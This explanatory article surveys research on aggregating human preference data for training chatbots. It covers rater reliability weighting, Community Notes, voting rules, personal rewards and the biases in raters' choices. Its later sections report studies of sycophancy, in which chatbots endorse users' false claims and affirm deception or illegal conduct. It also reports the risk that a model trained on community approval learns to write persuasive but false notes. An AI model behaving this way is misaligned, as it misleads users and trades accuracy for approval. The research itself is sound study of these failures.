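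Crowd-PrefRL calculates the raters' weights using a method called the spectral meta-learner. The weights are the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the raters' choices. Raters who tend to agree with the rest get larger weights, and the weighted vote decides each pair. The method assumes that raters' errors are independent and that most raters share the same idea of good behaviour.

Chhan and colleagues generated 100 crowds of seven raters, 100 of 11 and 100 of 15. The weighted vote made fewer errors than the majority in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. It also beat the best individual rater in nearly all of them. The advantage was larger when some raters were much more reliable than others.

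They then trained simulated robots using two crowds of 15. In one crowd, weighting had reduced label errors by about four points, and robots trained on the weighted choices earned higher rewards than those trained on majority choices in all three tasks. In two of the tasks, they came close to robots trained on the correct choices. In the other crowd, the two methods had similar error rates, and weighting helped only a little. Chhan and colleagues suggest that small improvements in the choices build up because the robot and its reward model learn in repeated rounds.

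In another experiment, 11 raters wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights separated the two groups, and most of the minority's weights were negative. This separation could help a developer find people who know something the majority doesn't. But a negative weight reverses a rater's vote, so if only the minority knew the truth about the wall, their choices of B would count as evidence for A.

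Huang and colleagues ran the Dawid-Skene algorithm on helpfulness ratings from two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers, MultiPref, which had 227 raters, and HelpSteer2. The average reliability in MultiPref was 0.65. The lowest scores there went mainly to raters who had judged very few comparisons, so those scores may reflect a lack of data more than poor work. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated everyone in the same position in the list of ratings as one person. Any gain on that dataset is therefore weaker evidence that the algorithm found the reliable people.

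Huang and colleagues trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and two related methods. They dropped the pairs that the algorithm classed as ties and gave disputed pairs less weight in the training loss. The table shows DPO results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on MultiPref. Both tests measure how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of an earlier GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

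| Treatment of raters' choices | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these choices | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| Majority choice | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Majority choice, least confident pairs dropped | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Majority choice, disputed pairs given less weight | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Dawid-Skene choice, equal weights | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Dawid-Skene choice, disputed pairs given less weight | 38.3% | 46.6% |

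Reliability estimation seems to have produced most of the gain, but part of the gain may come from removing pairs. The share of MultiPref comparisons classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%, which left a smaller and less ambiguous training set. Results for other models and training methods were less consistent. With DPO on MultiPref, for example, a Qwen model's Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

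None of these results measures factual accuracy. The algorithm estimated which answer was more helpful overall, a question that often has no right answer, and language models judged the final results.

Huang and colleagues' formula for weighting disputed pairs would also treat the Great Wall pair differently from the 24-to-1 calculation. It adds up the reliability scores on each side, and two raters with scores of 0.9 have the same total, 1.8, as three with scores of 0.6. The formula therefore treats the pair as evenly split and gives it the lowest possible weight, 0.5 at the standard setting, even though the probability that B is correct is 0.96. A unanimous pair gets 0.88, even if all the raters believe the same legend.

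### Soft labels, dropped pairs and expert review

A developer can handle split votes without estimating each rater's reliability. Suppose five independent raters judge many pairs that each contain one true and one false answer. Each rater is right 70% of the time on ordinary pairs and 40% of the time on pairs involving a popular error. The developer could train on soft labels, keep only unanimous choices or send every split vote to an expert who is right 90% of the time.

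| Treatment | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with a popular error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | 84% correct | 32% correct |
| Soft labels | True answer scores 0.85 higher | True answer scores 0.41 lower |
| Keep unanimous pairs only | 17% kept, of which 99% correct | 9% kept, of which 12% correct |
| Expert decides every split | 91% correct | 83% correct |

A soft label set to the share of raters who chose an answer still favours the false answer when most of them are wrong. The developer could instead set the label to the probability that the answer is true, calculated from the raters' reliability. For the Great Wall pair, a label of 0.96 for B would give a fitted score gap of ln 24, or 3.18, in B's favour.

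Dropping pairs on which raters split works very well for ordinary errors but backfires for popular ones. Few pairs with a popular error remain, and although these choices look unusually trustworthy to the developer, 88% of them mark the false answer as the winner.

Gooding and Mansoor tested how agreement between raters affects reward models. They trained each version on 2,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, choosing the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a balanced spread or a random sample. They then compared the models' scores for summaries of news articles with experts' marks, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the model ranked the summaries in the same order as the experts and 0 means no relationship.

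| Comparisons used for training | Correlation with factual consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Random sample | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Spread of agreement levels | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The model trained on a spread of agreement levels best predicted raters' choices on new pairs, but it was much worse at tracking factual consistency than the one trained on the highest-agreement pairs. This may be because raters tend to agree when a summary plainly contradicts its source. The result may not carry over to the Great Wall example, because factual consistency here means matching the source article, and the summary raters could see the original posts.

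Expert review works best on popular errors, because at least one of five raters usually spots the error. If each rater is right 40% of the time, they split on 91% of pairs. If the error is so widespread that each is right only 10% of the time, they all choose the false answer on 59% of pairs, and the expert never sees those pairs. A developer can catch some of these errors by sending the expert a random sample of unanimous pairs.

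Cost is the main drawback. Raters who are right 70% of the time also split on 83% of ordinary pairs, so the expert would have to judge most of them. The expert also needs a narrow question about accuracy, because MultiPref's experts often disagreed about which answer was better overall.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for agreement across opposing viewpoints. Contributors write short notes on posts that may be misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Notes that score highly enough appear under the post for everyone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method under the system's original name. It predicts each rating, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful, with this formula:

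predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's, f_n, are positive or negative numbers that the algorithm estimates from past ratings; raters aren't asked about their politics. Whether a note appears publicly depends on i_n, its helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the 2022 version, i_n had to be at least 0.40.

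The fitting process penalizes large values, and it penalizes i_n five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. The algorithm therefore uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as it can. A note gets a high score only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. All 90 rate one note helpful and none of the ten do, so it has 90% approval. In each group, 80% rate a second note helpful. Without the penalties, leniency and the general tendency, the formula gives the first note a score of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0.5, and the second a score of 0.8 and a viewpoint of 0. The second note scores higher with fewer supporters because its support doesn't depend on viewpoint.

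Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in December 2021 to test several ways of selecting notes. People who saw a note chosen by this type of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by a simple rule requiring at least 84% of ratings to be helpful. In a second survey in April 2022, the reduction for the algorithm's notes was 26%. The surveys measured agreement with the posts, not whether the notes were true, so a persuasive but false note on a correct post could have had the same effect.

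*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97% of those it examined were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a favourable topic for this method because people disagree about them along familiar lines and good sources are easy to find.

The method helps against errors that one side believes and the other rejects, but it does little against the legend of the Great Wall, which people across the political spectrum believe. If raters from both sides found answer A helpful, the algorithm would treat their agreement as a sign of quality. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's official version still gives each rater and each note only one number for viewpoint, to avoid overfitting. If that number mostly reflects politics, the algorithm has no separate way to represent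 a split between people who know a subject and people who don't.

Community Notes has also judged raters by how well they agree with the consensus. In the 2022 version, a rater's ratings counted in the final scoring only if at least 66% of their eligible ratings matched the provisional verdict. This rule and a check on the notes that raters had written themselves together removed about half of all raters. In September 2022, X (then Twitter) began basing the right to write notes on a similar record of agreement.

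In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found signs that this rule encouraged conformity. The share of raters aligned with the minority viewpoint fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and their alignment with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Twitter also changed owners in October 2022, so other events may have contributed. If the rule was the cause, raters had begun to predict the verdict instead of reporting what they thought, which would make their votes less independent.

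Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable after the algorithm accounts for viewpoint, leniency and the note itself. A rater can therefore disagree with the majority without losing influence. The method predicted new ratings better than the existing algorithm. But a rater who consistently rates false notes as helpful can be just as predictable as one who consistently rejects them.

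### Training models to write helpful notes

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using these ratings to train language models to write notes, while leaving the rating to people. In their method, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, a reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft note. The developer would combine these predictions into an expected value of i_n and use it as the reward. A note that appealed strongly to one side would earn less than one that both sides found helpful.

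Li and colleagues warn that a model trained this way could learn to write persuasive notes that are false. A capable model could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, which would make errors harder for raters to spot. They also expect that notes would become bland, because inoffensive writing is a safe way to earn the reward. They suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches, and giving raters AI help with checking claims.

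Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe a related system, an AI note writer that uses two versions of the company's Grok model. One of them, CN Grok, has had extra training on what contributors previously found helpful. Other programs then filter the drafts. When a post contains images or video, one of these programs compares it with screenshots of the cited sources. In June 2026, the system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that earned "Helpful" status. Of the ratings given to its notes, 29% went to notes that became "Helpful", compared with 17% for the most successful human writers.

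These figures show that the system is good at writing notes that contributors approve of, but Miller and colleagues did not separately check whether its notes were more accurate. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a related pilot in which contributors rate an AI draft and suggest changes. Before they see a draft, a language model estimates its accuracy, and low-scoring drafts are rejected. That check doesn't depend on what raters believe, but it can miss an error that is common in the model's training text.

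## One reward for raters who want different things

Some people want a one-line answer and others want an explanation. Neither preference is incorrect, so a developer can't resolve the disagreement by working out which raters are reliable. A reward model still gives each answer a single number, which has to reflect somebody's preferences.

Suppose the chatbot produces two correct answers about the Great Wall, a short no and a longer one that explains why the wall is too narrow to see. Out of 100 raters, 60 slightly prefer the short answer because it saves them a few seconds, and 40 strongly prefer the long one because they need the explanation. Say the preferred answer is worth 1 to each of the 60 and 10 to each of the 40, and the other answer is worth nothing to them. Averaged over all 100 raters, the short answer is worth 0.6 and the long one 4.

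If all the raters choose the answer they prefer, the short answer wins 60% of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model scores it 0.405 higher. The choices don't record how strong each preference is, so training pushes the chatbot towards the short answer even though its average value is lower. Asking raters how strongly they feel would recover some of this information. But one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better", and raters who knew that strong ratings counted for more would have a reason to exaggerate.

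### Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled reward model learns when raters differ in ways that the data does not record. They proved that it ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. In an election, a candidate's Borda count is one point for every rival that each voter ranks lower. For chatbot answers, it is the average probability of winning a comparison:

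Borda count of A = average of P(A beats X) over every other answer X

The proof assumes that there is unlimited data, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. Borda count follows the majority when there are only two answers, but with three or more it can rank one answer above another that most raters prefer.

Suppose the chatbot also writes a rambling answer, in which the explanation is hard to find amid a history of the Ming dynasty. The 60 raters rank the answers, from best to worst, as short, long, rambling, while the 40 rank them as long, rambling, short.

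| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against rambling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer now has the highest score, although no rater has changed their preference between it and the short answer. The fitted Bradley-Terry model predicts that 58% of raters would choose the long answer over the short one, but only 40% do. Voting theorists call the short answer a Condorcet winner because it beats every other answer head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can fail to select such an answer.

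Here the change happens to favour the answer with the higher average value, but only because a poor answer was added. Raters could also manipulate the result. If the 60 pretended to prefer the rambling answer to the long one, the short answer would win with a Borda count of 60%, against 50% for rambling and 40% for long. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

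They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the money.

Pooling does not always go wrong like this. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda count ranks answers by average value if the differences between raters act like random noise with the same spread for every answer. They also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons, because some populations of raters make exactly the same choices even though their average values for the answers differ.

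### How much value comparisons can lose

Real raters are inconsistent, and how inconsistent they are partly reflects how much they care. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values. The 60 raters gain only 1 from the short answer, so they choose it 73% of the time, while the other 40 almost always choose the long one. The short answer then wins 44% of comparisons, so the long answer gets the higher score.

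This doesn't work for stronger preferences, because the logistic curve flattens out. If the short answer were worth 3 to the 60 raters, they would choose it 95% of the time. It would win 57% of all comparisons and score higher, even though its average value would be 1.8, against 4 for the other answer.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the loss can get. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value a chatbot could achieve to the average value it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half the average value possible. Values run from 0 to 1, and β measures how closely people's choices follow them. At β = 5, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 99.3% of the time.

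If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10. The proof uses populations whose choices don't reveal which answer has the highest average value. For example, at β = 5, suppose 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, but its average value is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others.

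Gölz and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a majority of comparisons. They compared the two both with and without a limit on how far the chatbot can move from the reference model.

| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β when β is large, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with β |
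| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. RLHF does worse with the limit because the reward model fits the most common pairs best. If the limit forces the chatbot to choose between two answers that raters seldom compared, the reward model may score them in the wrong order. When the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound.

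These guarantees are for the worst possible population, so they don't show how much value a typical chatbot loses. They do apply to public rankings that use the same formula. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top chatbot on Arena could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

### Evidence from PRISM and Malaysia

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to study how these differences vary around the world. In late 2023, the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave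 them no guidelines on what made an answer good.

In Kirk and colleagues' study, the models' ranking depended on who was rating. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Even the most popular model among a representative US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when shown with three others. Random choice would give 25%, and some of the variation must come from raters' inconsistency. When the researchers picked a model using ratings from 100 white Americans, average satisfaction across the whole sample tended to rise, but non-white participants were worse off than when a representative group chose.

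Participants agreed much more about the importance of accuracy than about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values. Before the conversations, they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, while reflecting their own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely across the scale. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the real range of views is probably wider.

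People can also find several answers acceptable without much disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 Malaysians and 107 questions drawn from local online discussions. Three participants judged each question, marking each of its three answers acceptable or not. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers each had the support of two or more participants, so keeping only the winner would discard an answer that most of them accepted.

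That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer with practical advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations, and gave coherent reasons for doing so. An ordinary comparison would have recorded one of these answers as the loser, without recording that the rater found both acceptable.

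### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can predict how scores vary across raters instead of giving only one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues' simplest version gives each answer an average score, μ, and a spread, s. The training loss when a rater chooses A over B is:

loss = −log Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the probability that a bell-curve variable falls below a given value. If the spread is wide, the developer can tell that something missing from the data affects how raters see the answer.

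They tested the idea on Anthropic's public comparisons, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Differences between answers explained 89% of the predicted variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness choices and 77% when it learned from the harmlessness choices. This fell to 53% when the model learned from both sets combined. The drop revealed the conflict, even though the model had no information about the two sets of instructions.

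The developer still has to turn each answer's range of scores into a single reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a score near the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that some raters would hate. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, this reduced the share of harmful answers that scored above safe ones from 32.1% to 13.4% in a version of the model that predicts probabilities for a set of fixed scores. The share for an ordinary reward model was 25.1%. Using a low score would not settle the choice between the short and long answers, since each is worthless to a large group.

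*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also predicts probabilities for a set of ratings, and the distribution can have two peaks. The long answer might have a 40% chance of a nine and a 60% chance of a three. The average, 5.4, would suggest that everyone finds it mediocre. But even a two-peaked prediction does not identify which users would give the nine.

### Protecting the worst-off group

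Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training the chatbot for whichever group it currently serves worst. Each group u has its own reward, r_u, and training tries to:

maximise (the lowest average r_u of any group − KL penalty)

The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance. The algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats both steps. In a test with two groups, it had sorted every rater correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 simulated the raters using opposing instructions, so real people would probably be harder to sort.

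Chakraborty and colleagues used similar simulated raters to show how a single reward model treats a minority.

| Majority to minority | Majority's choices predicted | Minority's choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

With a two-to-one split between the groups, the reward model already predicted the minority's choices slightly less accurately than a coin toss. The researchers then trained chatbots and had GPT-4 compare them with the original chatbot by each group's standards. For one pair of groups, the chatbot trained for the worst-off group won 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward won 56.0% and 52.0% when the reward was based on equal amounts of data from both groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the split was ten to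 one. The tests used only 50 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The method can greatly reduce average value. In the short-and-long example, it would give the long answer one time in 11, because both groups then get an average value of 0.91. Always giving the long answer would average 4. The result also depends on measuring both groups' rewards on the same scale. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group looks worst off.

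*MPO* (2025) compares this method with maximising a weighted sum of several rewards. If the developer knew the true values, the long answer would score higher with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. To choose the weights, the developer must decide how much each group matters, which can't be determined from comparisons.

### Separate and personal rewards

A developer can avoid the compromise by giving different people different answers. In the example, sending the short answer to the 60 and the long one to the 40 gives an average value of 4.6, more than either answer alone. When one user wants formal answers and another wants casual ones, a shared reward model gives both styles about the same score and satisfies neither user, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026).

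*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several ways to build a personal reward. The reward model can read the user's past choices, or a written summary of them, along with each new answer. It can also compress those choices into a list of numbers that represents the user, or adjust some of its parameters for each person. A useful check on these methods, included in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), is whether a person's own reward predicts their new choices better than a randomly chosen stranger's does.

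The main obstacle is how little data each person provides. PRISM has about five conversations per participant. On one dataset, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) used 50 comparisons from each new user to adapt reward models, far more than most people would knowingly provide. Larger models may not make up for the missing information. In *P-GenRM* (2026), a reward model with eight billion parameters correctly predicted 63.3% of choices on data from PRISM, and one with 70 billion predicted 63.4%.

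Working with groups requires less data from each person. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one chatbot that uses account information, such as settings and memory, to tell which groups a user belongs to, and the groups can overlap. With enough data, the distortion for each group is at most D. It approaches 1, which means no loss, when nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the chatbot is allowed to give. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

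Providing the same guarantee to a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as providing it to a group that makes up 10%.

### Explicit voting rules

Developers can also choose a voting rule instead of getting Borda count by default. Nash learning follows a rule called maximal lotteries, which treats choosing an answer as a game between two players. Each player picks a mix of answers, and the winner is the one whose answers raters prefer more often. The chatbot learns a mix whose answers raters prefer at least half the time, whatever mix the opponent picks.

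If one answer beats all the others head to head, this mix contains only that answer. The short answer would win again, even with the rambling one in the pool. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the chatbot gives each answer a third of the time. The mix avoids Borda count's sensitivity to poor answers, but when raters choose consistently, it still ignores how much they care. In the original example, the mix gives everyone the short answer, for an average value of 0.6.

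### The case for one shared reward

A single reward is simpler to train and test than several, and it uses every rater's comparisons. Splitting the data by group leaves fewer comparisons for each reward, so it makes sense only if the groups differ enough to outweigh that loss. Much of what people want from a chatbot is the same, such as code that runs and instructions they can follow.

Some products also need one standard. A government office's chatbot, for example, should probably give everyone the same account of the rules. Giving less weight to extreme preferences can also be an advantage. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme wishes could be dangerous, and a reward based on average value would let a small group with strong enough preferences outweigh everyone else.

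However, the Pell Grant example shows that a shared reward can fail the people who most need an answer, even when the average rating is high. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people won't fix that.

When raters disagree about length or tone, developers can often keep one reward model and give it more information. For example, if the input includes a user's request for a short answer, the model can score short answers higher. Separate rewards are more useful when people don't know what to ask for, like a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant.

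### False beliefs that look like tastes

Personal rewards are riskier for factual questions. Suppose four out of five users know that the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon and the fifth believes the legend. A pooled reward favours the correct answer B for everyone, so the fifth user learns that the legend is false. A personal reward trained on the fifth user's choices favours the false answer A. Together, the personal rewards predict all five users' choices perfectly, which hides the disagreement that might have prompted someone to check the fact.

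In the original three-to-two split, the pooled reward would give all five users the false answer, while personal rewards would give it only to the three who believe it. Personalisation helps people who are right when the majority is wrong, but it never corrects anyone's mistaken belief. Sorting raters into groups has the same problem, because the algorithm uses only their choices, which don't show whether a group has a shared taste or a shared mistake.

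*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that remember their users, counts accepting a user's false claims as a form of sycophancy. Evidence that personalisation makes this worse is mixed so far. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored user profiles to more agreement with users in several models, though not in GPT 5.1. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), personalisation did not significantly change how often eight of nine models accepted users' incorrect beliefs, and the ninth accepted them less often. Those experiments only gave existing chatbots information about a user. Training on a personal reward could have a stronger effect, because it would directly reward the chatbot for accepting a false claim.

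A developer can reduce the risk by rejecting answers with false claims before personalising anything, using evidence that doesn't depend on the user's beliefs. The developer can then use the personal reward to choose among the remaining answers. The user who believes the legend might get a gentle correction with an explanation, while someone else might get a one-word no. This approach also fits the stated preferences of PRISM's participants, nearly all of whom rated factuality as important.

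The first step can go wrong if a question has more than one correct answer. Chua and colleagues use the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A checker that accepted only 1957 would reject 1963, which many people in Sabah and Sarawak have good reason to give. The best answer gives both dates and explains what happened in each year.

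## Where raters' choices depart from accuracy

A rater who chooses a false answer over a true one may have missed the error, or may have seen it and cared more about something else. Since 2023, several research groups have measured how much accuracy affects people's judgments of chatbot answers, and what else does. Most of the evidence comes from overall ratings or choices that people made without strict instructions to put accuracy first.

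### Factual errors and overall marks

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers check answers for ten types of error, including false claims, refusals, repetition and bad formatting. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same answers from one to five, using whatever criteria they thought important. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models.

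The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall mark when the other types stayed the same. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Making false claims and misrepresenting text the user supplied lowered it much less. Four types of error had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of answers contained them. By these estimates, a chatbot that declined to discuss the Great Wall would tend to get a lower mark than one that gave the false answer A.

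The low weight for false claims doesn't prove that people tolerate them. The people giving overall marks may not have noticed the errors that the error-checkers found. The checkers also agreed less about false claims (an AC1 of 0.64) than about refusals (0.94), and random mistakes in spotting false claims make their effect on the overall mark look smaller than it is.

Raters' general impression of an answer can affect their judgment of its accuracy, even when they are asked to look for errors separately. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers written for a different request, such as a summary of the wrong article. The mismatch didn't make the answers any less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. Raters still reported more factual errors in the mismatched answers.

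### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and in either simple or complex language. Crowdworkers rated 1,500 of the answers. The researchers, acting as experts, checked 300 examples for each type of error.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer errors in cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious answers than in those written without special instructions.

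The correlation with overall quality marks was 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complex language, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Neither figure shows that style caused the higher marks, because a chatbot may also sound more assured when its answer is good. Command 52B got similar marks to Llama 2 13B with less assertive answers, so people don't always need a confident tone to rate an answer highly.

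The researchers knew what effect they were looking for, and they acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased. They also tested only models available in 2023. Their result matters most for true answers that express doubt. Answer B is a plain no, so it sounds about as confident as answer A. If B had said that the wall was probably too narrow to see, it would have been just as correct, but raters would have been less likely to choose it.

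### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 comparisons from the part of Anthropic's public data where raters chose the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. Each feature, φ, was 1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted a weight, α, for each feature:

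P(A chosen) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap split into named features. It predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

How well an answer matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of raters' choices. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues had people choose between answers that corrected a user's mistaken belief and convincing ones that confirmed it. People tended to choose the correction, but not reliably.

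Agreeing with users is often appropriate, since they are often right. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI model on three sets of comparisons to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to grade how far each answer endorsed it, from a strong challenge to explicit agreement.

| Comparisons | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable |
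|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data, crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors to the site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two sets and 52% in the third. Some of this preference was for answers that agreed with users who were right. When a user made a valid factual claim, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, both in Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena.

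Results for claims that deserved a challenge were mixed. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, but favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters do not generally prefer flattery, although raters in some datasets favour it for particular kinds of claim.

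Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, fitted a formula like Sharma's to about 5,200 Chatbot Arena votes, using 29 properties of the answers. In the 388 conversations where the user expressed a subjective view, voters favoured support for that view above every other property. Voters paid little attention to whether an answer corrected mistakes or biases in the user's question.

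A chatbot's agreement can do harm even when no fact is in dispute. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deception or illegal behaviour. This is a relative increase, so if people approved of 40% of the actions, the chatbots would have approved of about 60%. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for their actions. The study concerns advice about personal conduct and did not measure whether raters choose false answers.

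### Length, formatting and citations

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the PRISM data to compare what people said they valued with what they rated highly. They analysed 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 people. They compared answers to the same opening question, adjusting for which model wrote each one and where it appeared, to estimate how much various features raised or lowered ratings on the 100-point scale.

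| Feature increased by one standard deviation | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the question | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Expressions of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

A standard deviation here is a typical difference between answers to the same question. An extra 5.56 points can decide a close comparison, but a person's ratings of the answers to one question typically spanned 52 points, so ratings depended on much more than length.

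PRISM's participants had said beforehand that factuality was important to them, but the survey didn't ask about length. They later perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, which may be why length mattered even to people who wanted accuracy. Participants may sometimes have been right, since a longer answer can contain more correct information, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were true.

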